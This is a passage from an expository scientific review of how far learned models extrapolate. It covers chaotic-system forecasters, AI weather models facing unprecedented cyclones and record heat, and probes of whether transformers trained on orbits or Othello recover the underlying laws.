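Lai and colleagues report the reverse ranking, with Panda ahead of DynaMix on their own test systems. Neither comparison is entirely fair. Hemmer and Durstewitz point out that Panda's training data included variations of the systems in DynaMix's test. DynaMix was trained on systems from the pool of founders used to generate Panda's data, and these may include ancestors of Panda's test systems. *ChaosNexus* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a newer design on Panda's systems and reports better long-run statistics on the same 9,300 test cases, with competitive point forecasts. Its model processes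 the context at several time scales at once, which suggests that model design still matters when the training systems are the same.

### Copying from the context

Copying from the context explains some of this success. Zhang and Gilpin found that Chronos forecast best when the last 30 points of the context resembled an earlier stretch of it. A model can then copy what followed the earlier stretch, which they call context parroting. Weather forecasters have long done the same by looking for a similar past day. The method works better here than on whole weather maps because a system whose attractor has a dimension of about 2 returns close to an earlier state within a few hundred points.

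Copying is only part of the explanation. Zhang and Gilpin cut a long context into short pieces and shuffled all but the last, and the forecasts were still better than with the last piece alone. Shuffling removed the full sequence of events but preserved information about which states and short movements were common. The context therefore also gives the model something like the system's occupation measure. This information loses its value if the system changes, and forecasts got steadily worse as the researchers made the time series less stationary.

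Researchers disagree about how well a copying model captures a chaotic system. Zhang and Gilpin argue that copying preserves the attractor's long-run properties. Hemmer and Durstewitz argue that it only appears to, and show Chronos settling into regular oscillations where the true motion never repeats. Much of the disagreement may come from the length of the forecasts. A model with 17 Lyapunov times of context can copy for another 10 without obviously repeating itself, but over 10,000 steps it will tend to return to the same stretch repeatedly, which produces a cycle.

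### What the context supplies

The pretrained models generalise to thousands of new systems, while Göring's networks could not generalise to a second basin of the system they were trained on. The two results come from different kinds of test. A pretrained model receives data from the system it has to forecast, and in the tests of Chronos and Panda, the forecast began where this context ended, so the context always came from the same basin as the forecast. Göring's networks received only a starting state from the second basin.

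Hemmer and Durstewitz gave DynaMix a short trajectory from a two-variable chemical oscillator and then started forecasts from states outside the range of that context. The forecasts still approached the correct cycle. This required information about the rule beyond the observed states, which must have come from the model's training on other systems. Pretraining can therefore act like SINDy's library, making some rules more plausible than others before any data from the new system arrive. But these forecasts led to the same cycle, so they don't test whether a model can find a second attractor.

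Pretraining could help a model forecast in a basin absent from its context only if the training systems made a second attractor plausible. The evolutionary algorithm that generated Panda's training systems discarded every trajectory that settled at a fixed point, as the Duffing weight does, so the training data contained no examples of a weight settling into one of two dips. A fairer test would use a collection of multistable systems, with contexts from one basin and forecasts in another.

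### Tipping points

A system can also leave its regime without being restarted elsewhere. Suppose the Duffing weight rests in the left dip while a slowly increasing force F pushes it to the right. As F grows, the dip becomes shallower and the resting point moves from −3.16 towards the hump. At the tipping point, F = 1.217, the resting point has reached −1.83 and the dip disappears. A small further increase in F then moves the weight 5.5 units, to the only remaining dip at 3.65, although the whole earlier increase moved it only 1.3 units.

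If the force builds up slowly, the record before the jump shows only the weight creeping along the left side of the track. A learner with the right library, measurements of F and sufficiently precise data could work out where the dip will vanish and where the weight will go. A flexible network has the same problem as in Göring's experiments, because all rules that agree on the left side fit the record equally well. If F is missing from the inputs, the rule itself will also seem to change.

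Researchers have tried to forecast behaviour beyond tipping points from data, but Göring and colleagues conclude that essentially all of this work assumed access to some observations from the regime being predicted. In a laboratory device, someone can collect these by pushing the weight over the hump. For the climate, they would have to come from the distant past or from simulations, and a model trained on simulations also inherits any errors in the simulated rule.

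## Weather forecasts beyond the historical record

The atmosphere has far more variables than the Duffing oscillator, and the climate is changing while models are trained on past weather. AI models now forecast ordinary weather very well. It is less clear whether they can forecast weather more extreme than any in their training data, partly because an event can break the record in one place but resemble earlier events elsewhere.

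### Learning from four decades of global weather

Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. It combines observations with a physics-based forecasting model to estimate the state of the whole atmosphere, including places where nobody took measurements. FourCastNet, one of the earlier AI models, describes each state with 20 variables on a grid of about a million points. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained their versions of FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015.

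During training, the network receives the state of the atmosphere at one time and predicts the state six hours later, though other models use steps of 12 or 24 hours. To forecast ten days ahead, the trained network makes 40 predictions in a row, each starting from the previous one. Its designers do not build in the equations of motion.

These 37 years contain only about 54,000 global states at six-hour intervals, far too few to find close matches for whole weather maps. But the same physics acts everywhere, so each state contains many examples of regional weather. The Earth's surface divides into about 500 regions of 1,000 by 1,000 kilometres, so the record contains about 27 million examples of how regional weather develops over six hours. The effective sample size is smaller because neighbouring regions and successive states are correlated. The network also benefits only if what it learns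 in one region applies in others.

This training works well by the usual measures. In their review, *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) report that GraphCast, an AI model, beat the main physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 90% of 1,380 measures. These are mostly averages over the whole globe and all test days, so they reveal little about rare events.

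### Removing the strongest cyclones from training

Sun and colleagues tested whether FourCastNet could learn about the strongest tropical cyclones from weaker ones. Average pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hectopascals (hPa), and a lower pressure at a cyclone's centre means a stronger cyclone. The researchers made one training set by removing every state with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, which is roughly the same as removing all cyclones of Category 3 and above on the five-step hurricane scale. They trained five networks, each starting from different random weights, on this set and on each of four others, for a total of 25 models.

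| Training set | States removed | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|---|
| Full | none | fairly good, somewhat too weak |
| Random | 25%, none with a strong tropical cyclone | about the same as Full |
| No strong cyclones | 25%, all those with tropical pressures below 988 hPa | far too weak |
| No strong Western Pacific cyclones | those with such pressures in that basin | some skill in that basin |
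| No strong North Atlantic cyclones | those with such pressures in that basin | some skill in that basin |

The test covered 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, which corresponds roughly to Category 5. Each model forecast every storm from 51 slightly different starting states.

Hurricane Lee in 2023 is a typical case. Its winds strengthened by 140 kilometres per hour within a day. Almost all forecasts from the Full and Random models reached Category 5 pressures, though about a day late. All forecasts from the models trained without strong cyclones had Lee weakening at first, then strengthening very slowly, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. Anyone relying on them would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and had no sign that the forecasts were wrong.

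Results were similar for the other storms. When a forecast began while the cyclone was weak, the deprived models had some skill for about a day, until the pressure approached 988 hPa and the strengthening slowed sharply. When it began with the cyclone stronger than any in training, they predicted that it would weaken. Yet they did as well as the Full models on global weather, Category 1 and 2 storms, and the tracks of the Category 5 storms. A shortage of data can't explain the failure, because the Random models had equally few training states.

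The way Sun and colleagues removed storms from the training data may have exaggerated the failure. Part of the training uses predictions two steps ahead, so they also had to remove the two states before each state below the threshold. The remaining data include storms at 992 hPa that stayed above 988 hPa for the next 12 hours, but none that fell below 988 hPa in that time. The deletion therefore changed how storms appear to develop near the threshold, as well as which states the data cover, and a model could learn that storms stop strengthening there. Any natural record has a similar bias near the intensity of its strongest storms, but far fewer storms come close to that limit.

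Messori and colleagues point to an earlier result by Scher and Messori on the Lorenz system. A network trained on the whole attractor reproduced it almost perfectly, but when the researchers removed any part of the attractor from the training data, the network did very poorly on that part.

### Strong storms in other places

The deprived models were still trained on examples of very low pressure, because Sun and colleagues kept storms from outside the tropics in the data. Pressure in these storms often falls below 988 hPa. The examples didn't help, probably because these storms work differently from tropical cyclones. A tropical cyclone draws its energy from heat released as water vapour condenses, and its strongest winds blow near the centre. Storms at higher latitudes draw theirs from the contrast between warm and cold air, and their winds are often light where the pressure is low. A model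 that learned this relation between wind and pressure would make wrong predictions for tropical cyclones.

Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. Models trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones predicted that every Category 5 storm tested there would strengthen, often to pressures well below 970 hPa. On 3 of the 13 storms, they did about as well as the Full models. Models trained without strong North Atlantic cyclones also kept some skill in that basin. This transfer between oceans wasn't guaranteed, because the inputs implicitly reveal the location, so the networks could have learned a separate rule for each ocean.

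The one-basin models were still generally worse than the Full models, perhaps because they had fewer examples of strong cyclones. The Western Pacific accounts for about 51% of the states removed to create the set without strong cyclones, and the North Atlantic for only about 9%.

Sun's group later called this kind of generalisation translocation, meaning that a model predicts an event unprecedented in one region from similar events in another. Their example was the rainfall that flooded Dubai in 2024, which was about twice the regional maximum in the training data. According to Messori and colleagues, GraphCast and AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, forecast it up to eight days ahead. Sun's group attributed this to the models having trained on dynamically similar events elsewhere. The cyclone experiment is stronger evidence than this single event because the researchers controlled which storms the models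 trained on.

A local record can therefore be in-distribution for a global model. In July 2022 the United Kingdom reached 40 °C for the first time, but many other places reach that temperature every summer. However, the storms outside the tropics show that the training data must contain cases where similar physical processes produced the same temperature or pressure. Climate scientists usually define an extreme by comparing one variable with local history, which is little help in judging whether such cases exist.

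### Good forecasts that break a physical balance

Above the lowest layer of a tropical cyclone, air circles the centre in a near balance of forces. The pressure force pulls it inwards, while the centrifugal force and the Coriolis force, which comes from the Earth's rotation, push it outwards. This gradient-wind balance is

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

where V is the wind speed around the centre, r the distance from it, f the strength of the Coriolis effect and g that of gravity. Z is the height at which the air has a given pressure. Consider a wind of 50 metres per second 50 kilometres from the centre, at 20 degrees latitude. The right-hand side is then about 0.0525 metres per second squared, so the surface of constant pressure must rise by about 5.4 metres for every kilometre outwards.

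Category 5 cyclones in ERA5 satisfy this balance at all distances. Forecasts from both the Full models and the models trained without strong cyclones violated it within about 200 kilometres of the centre. The Full models could therefore predict how a Category 5 cyclone would strengthen without reproducing one of its main physical relations. The models trained without strong cyclones did not violate the balance noticeably more, so the violation probably doesn't explain why they failed. Sun and colleagues conclude that the missing examples mattered more, and that even enforcing the balance in training might not help with unprecedented storms.

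### Why even a perfect average underpredicts records

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhongwei Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) examined grid points worldwide where the weather in 2018 or 2020 broke a local record from the training period. Messori and colleagues report that 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land. Across all days, the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi mostly beat HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. For records, HRES was better at nearly all forecast ranges. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin. Zhang's group attributed these errors to the models' limited ability to extrapolate.

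Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, argue that these results don't establish such a limit. The three AI models are deterministic, meaning they give a single forecast instead of a range. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, explain that training on squared error favours the average of all plausible outcomes. If a storm is equally likely to pass over either of two towns, bringing winds of 40 metres per second to one and leaving 10 in the other, the best forecast by squared error is 25 in both, even though neither town will have that wind.

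The average forecast also looks bad when researchers select cases by their outcome. Suppose that on certain days the true distribution of the afternoon temperature is normal, with a mean of 38 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C, and that the local record is 40 °C. The correct average forecast is 38 °C. About 16% of these days break the record, and their mean temperature is 41.05 °C, so the forecast is on average 3.05 °C too low for them. About 2% of the days exceed the record by at least 2 °C. Their mean is 42.75 °C, which is 4.75 °C above the forecast. The forecast never predicts a record, and its error grows with the margin by which the record is broken, even though no better average forecast was possible.

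In general, if μ is the perfect average forecast, Z the outcome and u the threshold, then

E[μ − Z | Z > u] = μ − E[Z | Z > u] < 0

whenever outcomes on both sides of the threshold are possible. Raising u makes the shortfall larger or leaves it unchanged. Growing underprediction is therefore what we should expect from a good deterministic model, whether or not it can extrapolate.

This doesn't fully explain why HRES did better on the same records. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) attributes the result to HRES being a single physical simulation, which does not shrink towards the average. But a random draw from the distribution in the example would also average 38 °C on record days, because the draw can't depend on what happens later. It would fall short by the same 3.05 degrees on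 average and have a larger squared error. HRES could do better only if it has useful information that such a draw lacks, if it shares errors with the data that define the truth, or if the AI averages are worse than ideal.

### The choice of reference data

The data that define the truth matter a great deal. Researchers can compare forecasts with ERA5, from which most AI models learn, or with ECMWF's operational analysis, the starting state for HRES. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid. They selected records using ERA5, then measured the errors of two-day forecasts against each reference:

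| Records | Errors measured against | HRES | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather | FuXi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C) | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Heat (°C) | operational analysis | 0.87 | 1.40 | 1.42 | 1.49 |
| Wind (m/s) | ERA5 | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| Wind (m/s) | operational analysis | 1.16 | 1.51 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

On heat records, HRES moves from last to first when the reference changes, although the forecasts and selected cases are identical. On wind records, HRES does better with either reference, so the evidence that deterministic AI models underpredict extreme winds is stronger. But these errors come from cases selected by outcome, so they can't show how much of the deficit comes from averaging and how much from poor extrapolation.

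### AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind

An ensemble avoids the averaging problem by giving many possible forecasts. If 10 of 50 members predict a record, the forecast probability of a record is 20%. The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.64 if the record is broken and 0.04 if it isn't. Averaging the score over all days, including those without a record, penalises false alarms as well as missed events and avoids selecting cases by outcome.

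Van Velthoven and colleagues compared how well four AI ensembles and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble forecast record heat and cold over land in 2022. They used the 1979–2021 records for each place and calendar month as the baseline, and scored the forecasts on how well they predicted both the chance of a record and its size. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble for heat records and 34–41% better for cold records. Ten days ahead, these advantages shrank to 2–10% and 9–17%.

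For heat, the advantage grew when the researchers raised the threshold beyond the old record. At two standard deviations of local variability above the record, the AI ensembles were 55–62% better two days ahead. But only 28 combinations of place and time in the whole year exceeded that threshold, and some of them probably belonged to the same heatwaves. Most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. The physics-based ensemble predicted such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred. In the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2, one of the AI ensembles, did about 18% worse than the physics-based ensemble on a score covering the full range of possible temperatures.

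Avoiding false alarms is part of forecasting, but it is weaker evidence of extrapolation than correctly predicting the extremes that occur. The records also came from ERA5, which may penalise the physics-based ensemble because its simulated climate differs slightly from ERA5's. The cold results are more convincing evidence of extrapolation because, at the same distance beyond the old record, all four AI ensembles did better on the cold extremes that occurred.

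For winds at the old record, three of the AI ensembles were 16–19% better than the physics-based one at forecasting two days ahead, while GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. For winds two standard deviations beyond the record, forecast ten days ahead, two of those three were about 5% worse than the physics-based one, and the third, ArchesWeatherGen, kept its advantage.

Wessel and colleagues also found that AI ensembles forecast record heat in 2022 better than a physics-based ensemble. Three days ahead, the Brier scores of WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast, were 24% and 21% better. A standard statistical correction improved the physics-based ensemble's score by 14%. Before correction, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–21% for the two AI ensembles. The correction reduced the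 physics-based ensemble's share to 9–16%, so many of its missed records came from local errors in temperature or spread that are simple to correct.

These scores used ECMWF's operational analysis as the truth. With ERA5 instead, the AI advantage became inconsistent, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. Wessel and colleagues therefore checked the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. On records there, WeatherNext 2 was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble three days ahead and 19% better three and a half days ahead, while WeatherGen was 7% and 16% better. This supports the AI advantage, but the check is not fully independent, because both reference datasets already incorporate the station measurements.

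Messori and colleagues still conclude that physics-based models forecast record-breaking events better than AI models do. Their formal review excludes preprints, and nearly all the studies of record-breaking events it covers used deterministic models, so it doesn't directly contradict the newer results. For heat, the best current evidence favours AI ensembles over ECMWF's 2022 ensemble.

These comparisons do not settle whether AI models can forecast events absent from all their training data. Every record in them is local, so translocation, or learning from similar events in other regions, could explain success on many of them. Some records may not exceed the local training data, because Wessel and colleagues defined records using the years to 2017, while the version of WeatherNext 2 behind the 2022 forecasts trained on data through 2021, according to Van Velthoven and colleagues. Wessel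 and colleagues say that their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

### The right place but weaker winds

A single score can mislead because a model can predict a tropical cyclone's position well and still underestimate its winds. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts of 178 cyclones of hurricane strength. For about 90% of the 41 cyclones in the 2025 season with enough usable forecasts, the model behind WeatherNext 2 assigned a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did. GenCast did so for 78%. Both models also located the strongest winds and lowest pressures more accurately than the ensemble, but they underestimated peak winds at short and medium range.

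This weakness may come from the training data rather than a failure to extrapolate. The models did most of their training on ERA5, whose own cyclone winds are too weak, and later training on the operational analysis did not remove the bias. A cyclone's track depends largely on large-scale winds, which are not rare. That also explains why Sun's deprived models could predict the paths of storms whose strength they got badly wrong.

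The AI ensembles largely preserved the relation between wind and pressure. Chalumeau and colleagues ranked the forecasts by wind speed and by pressure, which removes any overall bias in strength. The correlation between the ranks was −0.83 for WeatherNext 2's model and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the operational analysis. This is a looser test than the gradient-wind balance because it checks whether storms with lower pressure have stronger winds, but not whether the forces balance at each distance from the centre.

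AI models also had mixed results on a cold front that crossed the US High Plains in December 2022. According to Messori and colleagues, temperatures fell by a record 13.8 °C in ten seconds. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted when and where the front would arrive better than operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the AI models did not reproduce the extreme contrast in temperature. The researchers who studied the front suggested that the AI models had learned the typical speed of such fronts. Learning a typical pattern can therefore help a model predict the timing of an unusual event, even if the model misses what makes the event unusual.

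### Forecasts in a warmer climate

According to Sun and colleagues, Rackow and colleagues found that AI models kept fairly robust short-range skill under climate change. This is encouraging evidence about one kind of covariate shift. A warmer atmosphere still obeys the same laws of motion, and a short forecast starts from a state that already contains much of the warming, so the model only has to predict how that state changes over a few days.

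Predicting the climate decades ahead differs from forecasting the weather because researchers want to know how often storms and heatwaves will occur as greenhouse gases, aerosols and land use change. If a model receives only the state of the atmosphere, a change in carbon dioxide affects the outcome without appearing among the inputs, so the relationship between inputs and outcome seems to change. Beucler and colleagues argue that a climate model must include such influences explicitly enough for researchers to vary each one independently. They doubt that a model can learn the climate's response from observations alone, because many future conditions have never occurred.

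The cyclone experiment also casts doubt on the popular practice of using fast AI models to simulate many long histories and count their rare events. If a model can't produce storms much stronger than those in its training data, thousands of simulated years won't reveal how often such storms occur. Researchers could add strong storms from physics-based simulations to the training data, but Sun and colleagues caution that the added storms would have to fit into realistic global weather. Messori and colleagues suggest training on simulations of warmer climates, but this approach remains largely untested for record-breaking weather.

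### Small disturbances and the butterfly effect

Researchers can also test what a model has learned by disturbing its starting state. Sun and colleagues describe work by Hakim and Masanam, who added highly localised disturbances quite unlike any pattern in the training data. The AI models still predicted the atmosphere's response, which is evidence that they had learned something about how weather develops and were not just reproducing past maps. But the disturbances were not extreme, so the result is compatible with the failure on strong cyclones.

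In the Lorenz system, every tenfold improvement in measuring the starting state extends the forecast by the same amount. In the atmosphere, smaller errors grow faster, so each improvement extends the forecast by less than the last, and even a nearly perfect measurement can't extend it beyond a certain limit. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found it in physics-based models but in none of the AI weather models they tested for it at the usual long time steps. In these AI models, small errors grew at the same moderate rate whatever their size. For larger disturbances, the two kinds of model behaved similarly.

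The researchers also trained networks to predict earlier weather from later weather. A network trained on ERA5 had useful skill for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Backward prediction should be practically impossible over long periods because friction and mixing erase information about the past. For example, no one can tell from a pendulum at rest how widely it once swung. Running the equations backwards also magnifies tiny errors until the calculation fails.

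Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both oddities to coarse-graining, the loss of small and fast motions from the training data. They tested this on a simplified system with 8 slow variables, which represent large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on all the variables at very short time steps reproduced something like the butterfly effect, and their backward predictions blew up. Networks trained only on the slow variables at longer time steps showed neither behaviour, and their error in forecasting those variables 4.5 days ahead was about a seventh as large.

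Their explanation is that the coarser networks learn how small motions typically affect large ones without following the small motions, where errors grow fastest. The networks therefore learn an approximate rule for large-scale weather that differs from the full equations of the atmosphere. This helps when forecasting next week's pressure map, but it is a drawback for studying how far ahead anyone could forecast, because the rule leaves out the error growth that sets the limit.

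Pangu-Weather provides a partial test on real weather data because it has separate networks trained for steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. With 24-hour steps, forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days and small errors grew slowly. With one-hour steps, small errors grew much faster, as they do in a physics-based model, but forecasts stayed useful for only 2.0 days. This fits the explanation, although the one-hour network makes 24 times as many predictions, so accumulated errors may account for some of the lost skill. The one-hour network also produced more variation at the smallest scales than is physically possible, so part of its rapid error growth may be an artefact.

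## Accurate prediction without the underlying rule

AI weather models can forecast next week's pressure map well with a rule that differs from the atmosphere's equations. This is possible because there is usually more than one rule that predicts accurately. Two such rules can give the same predictions in practically every training and test case, but different predictions once conditions change.

### Rules that ordinary tests can't tell apart

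A learning problem is underspecified if several rules do equally well on the training data and on new data from the same distribution, but make different predictions on other data. The learner's inductive bias then determines which rule it learns. In shortcut learning, the learned rule relies on a cue that merely accompanies the outcome in the training data. The linear model that classified animals mainly by the background of the photograph had learned a shortcut.

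Suppose the background is misleading in one of every 10,000 photographs from the original source. A test on 1,000 new photographs from that source has a 90% chance of including no such picture, so a classifier that uses only the background and one that uses only the animal's shape will probably both score 100%. In zoos, where the background is misleading in 20% of photographs, the background classifier will be wrong 20% of the time, while the shape classifier will still make no errors. Even in a test on 100,000 photographs from the original source, their scores would differ by only about 0.01 percentage points.

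Planetary motion is the classic example. Ancient astronomers matched the planets' positions by adding circles upon circles, and Krishnan (2025), in *Epicycles All The Way Down*, compares today's language models to that approach. Kepler later described the orbits as ellipses, and Newton explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. For a single planet orbiting a star undisturbed, Kepler's ellipse and Newton's law give the same positions. If a passing body knocks the planet off course, the old ellipse no longer predicts its position, but Newton's law can still predict its path from its new position and velocity.

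### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested which kind of rule a neural network learns from orbits. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position from the earlier ones. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999. One step ahead, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had guessed that each planet stays where it is.

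To find out what the network had learned, they used an inductive bias probe. It relies on the fact that no learner can extrapolate from a few examples without preferring some rules to others, so its extrapolations reveal its preferences. The probe had four steps:

1. The researchers made 100 small data sets from the true state of the orbits, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. In each set, the value to predict was a different random linear function of that state, given for 100 points.
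2. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the transformer on each set, which means that they continued its training on the new data.
3. They ran all 100 copies on the same held-out orbits.
4. For many pairs of points, they measured how similar the copies' predictions were, and compared this with the predictions of an oracle, a simple model that received the true state directly.

The transformer often gave similar predictions for very different Newtonian states and different predictions for very similar ones. If it had extrapolated from the Newtonian state, its predictions would have been similar wherever the oracle's were.

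A second test asked for the force itself. After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the transformer predicted the remaining forces poorly. The researchers then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula, on its predictions. The true law is m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples:

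| Sample | Formula that best fitted the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five equations don't even contain the distance. They aren't evidence that the network had worked out five laws, because the search could combine only a few operations, such as sines, exponentials and inverses, and it returns an equation even if the predictions follow no simple law. But the same search recovered Newton's law in all five samples from an oracle that received the true state, so the task was feasible.

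### The same probe on a board game

Vafa and colleagues also tested networks trained to predict the next move in Othello from the previous moves. Here the state is the position of the pieces on the board. For each small data set, they gave every board a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned the networks to predict it. They then scored the networks separately on whether they gave the same label to different sequences of moves that lead to the same board, and on whether they gave different labels to different boards. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

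In Othello, the transformer's preferred move was legal 99.9% of the time, but its two scores were only 0.70 and 0.62. A transformer that started from random weights, without prior training on Othello, scored 0.71 and 0.84. On a simpler problem, a counter moving along a line of five positions, an older type of recurrent network did better, scoring 0.78 and 0.92. The transformer scored only 0.48 and 0.68 on this problem, although every network tested made only legal moves.

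The Othello networks seem to have learned a substitute for the board. They tended to treat two boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When researchers fine-tuned one network to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced pieces but still got the set of legal moves right. Next-move training does little to make a network distinguish between boards with the same legal moves.

The Othello training still helped with another task. When the researchers trained the transformers to tell which colour had more pieces, the one already trained on Othello was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the one that wasn't. It must have retained useful information about the board, even though it didn't rely on the board when it had to extrapolate from 100 examples.

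### Does the probe destroy what it measures?

The main objection to the probe is that fine-tuning changes the network under examination. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment with the network's weights frozen, fitting only a linear formula to predict the force from the activity in one layer. On 50 test sets with unfamiliar conditions, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05. The fine-tuning data contained only one value for the star's mass, and training on them weakened the network's information about speed and distance.

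Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was. On a simulated supernova, where the original network predicted poorly, the frozen readout of energy was off by 140% on average. The fine-tuned network was off by only 18%, apparently because it had learned to estimate energy during the test.

The 0.91 is probably somewhat too high, because Internò and colleagues chose the layer by its performance on the same 50 test sets. The formula they extracted is only approximate, with an inverse-square term and a leftover term that depends on distance and mass. A readout shows that the force can be calculated from the network's activity, but not that the network uses it. Vafa and colleagues had already made this point about readouts in general.

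Both findings may therefore be right, since the network could contain information about the force without using it when it learns a new task from a little data. The information the network uses matters more for generalisation under distribution shift than the information others can read from it. But an evaluation that fine-tunes all the weights on narrow data can't cleanly separate the two.

### Finding the force by changing the training

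*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the original network received its data. Each coordinate fell into one of 7,000 bins, and each bin started with its own random vector, so the network started with no information about which bins were neighbours. Training only partly corrected this. The best linear readout of a coordinate from the learned vectors had an R² of 0.86, and the remaining error makes it hard to calculate the distances that gravity depends on.

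Liu and colleagues replaced the bins with continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct small errors. It then predicted orbits well, but it seemed to do so by fitting an ellipse to the path, as Kepler did. When it received 100 past positions, linear readouts recovered the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it received only the last two positions, they recovered the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

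A standard approximation shows why two positions favour Newton. If r(t) is the position at time t and Δt the interval between positions, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. The only missing quantity is a(t), the acceleration due to gravity, so a network given two positions has to work it out. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and follow the curve.

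The networks with longer contexts also made more accurate forecasts, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who chose between the networks by test accuracy would therefore have chosen one that fits an ellipse. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based network to cope better with conditions unlike its training data, but they present this as speculation. They knew from Newtonian mechanics that two positions are enough to predict the next one, but researchers studying a system with unknown laws wouldn't know how far to shorten the context.

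Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins and changed the training targets instead. Training the network to also predict each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, reduced its average squared position error from 1.08 to 0.14 square astronomical units. The size of the gain is uncertain because the three runs without this target varied widely. Recovering the force was harder. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement in direction, the best variant raised the post-fine-tuning score from 0.34 to 0.54, in a single pretraining run.

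A version of the network that calculated interactions between pairs of bodies had less than half the error of its closest rivals on standard orbit forecasts, but the variant with the most accurate force directions did better on very elongated orbits and on much longer forecasts. World models are networks that predict how an environment will change. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) finds more generally that the current objectives for training them fail to recover the data-generating process.

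### When good performance requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that under some conditions an agent cannot do without the underlying rule. Their theorem concerns interventions, in which something outside a system changes one of its variables. A causal model specifies which variables directly affect which others, and how strongly, so it can predict the effects of an intervention. The theorem states that if an agent makes nearly the best possible decisions under a wide enough range of interventions, those decisions determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its score.

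Suppose that 30% of a hospital's patients have an infection, and that 80% of patients with a fever are infected. These figures are consistent with infections causing fevers or with fevers causing infections, and a doctor doesn't need to know which to diagnose ordinary patients. Now suppose every patient is given a pill that causes a fever. Infections in fact cause fevers and not the reverse, so the infection rate stays at 30%. A doctor who relies on the old correlation will diagnose an infection in every patient and be wrong about 70% of them.

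An observer can also work out probabilities from the doctor's decisions. Imagine a group in which a share p of patients took the pill and the rest were deliberately infected. The doctor knows p but can't examine anyone. The infected share of the group is 0.3p + (1 − p), which falls below 0.5 when p passes 0.714, so a good doctor will switch from "infected" to "not infected" at that point. An observer who sees the switch can calculate the infection rate after the pill as 1 − 1/(2 × 0.714), or 30%. If fevers caused infections, the rate would be 80% and the doctor would never switch. The proof applies the same idea to whole networks of variables, using mixtures of interventions to find the points at which the best decision changes.

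The theorem needs several assumptions:

- The variables have finitely many values, and the best decision depends on their probabilities. A negligible set of finely balanced problems is excluded.
- The decision does not affect the variables that determine its success. This covers diagnosis and prediction, but not driving a car.
- The agent does well under all mixtures of local interventions on every relevant variable, including those it can't observe. A local intervention changes a variable in a way that depends only on its own value, for example by fixing it or adding a constant.
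- The agent knows which intervention has occurred. This makes its task easier, so an agent that has to find out for itself needs at least as much causal knowledge.

If the agent's decisions are perfect, they determine the causal model exactly. If they fall slightly short of the best possible score, the error in the model grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be impossible to recover. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions under these interventions.

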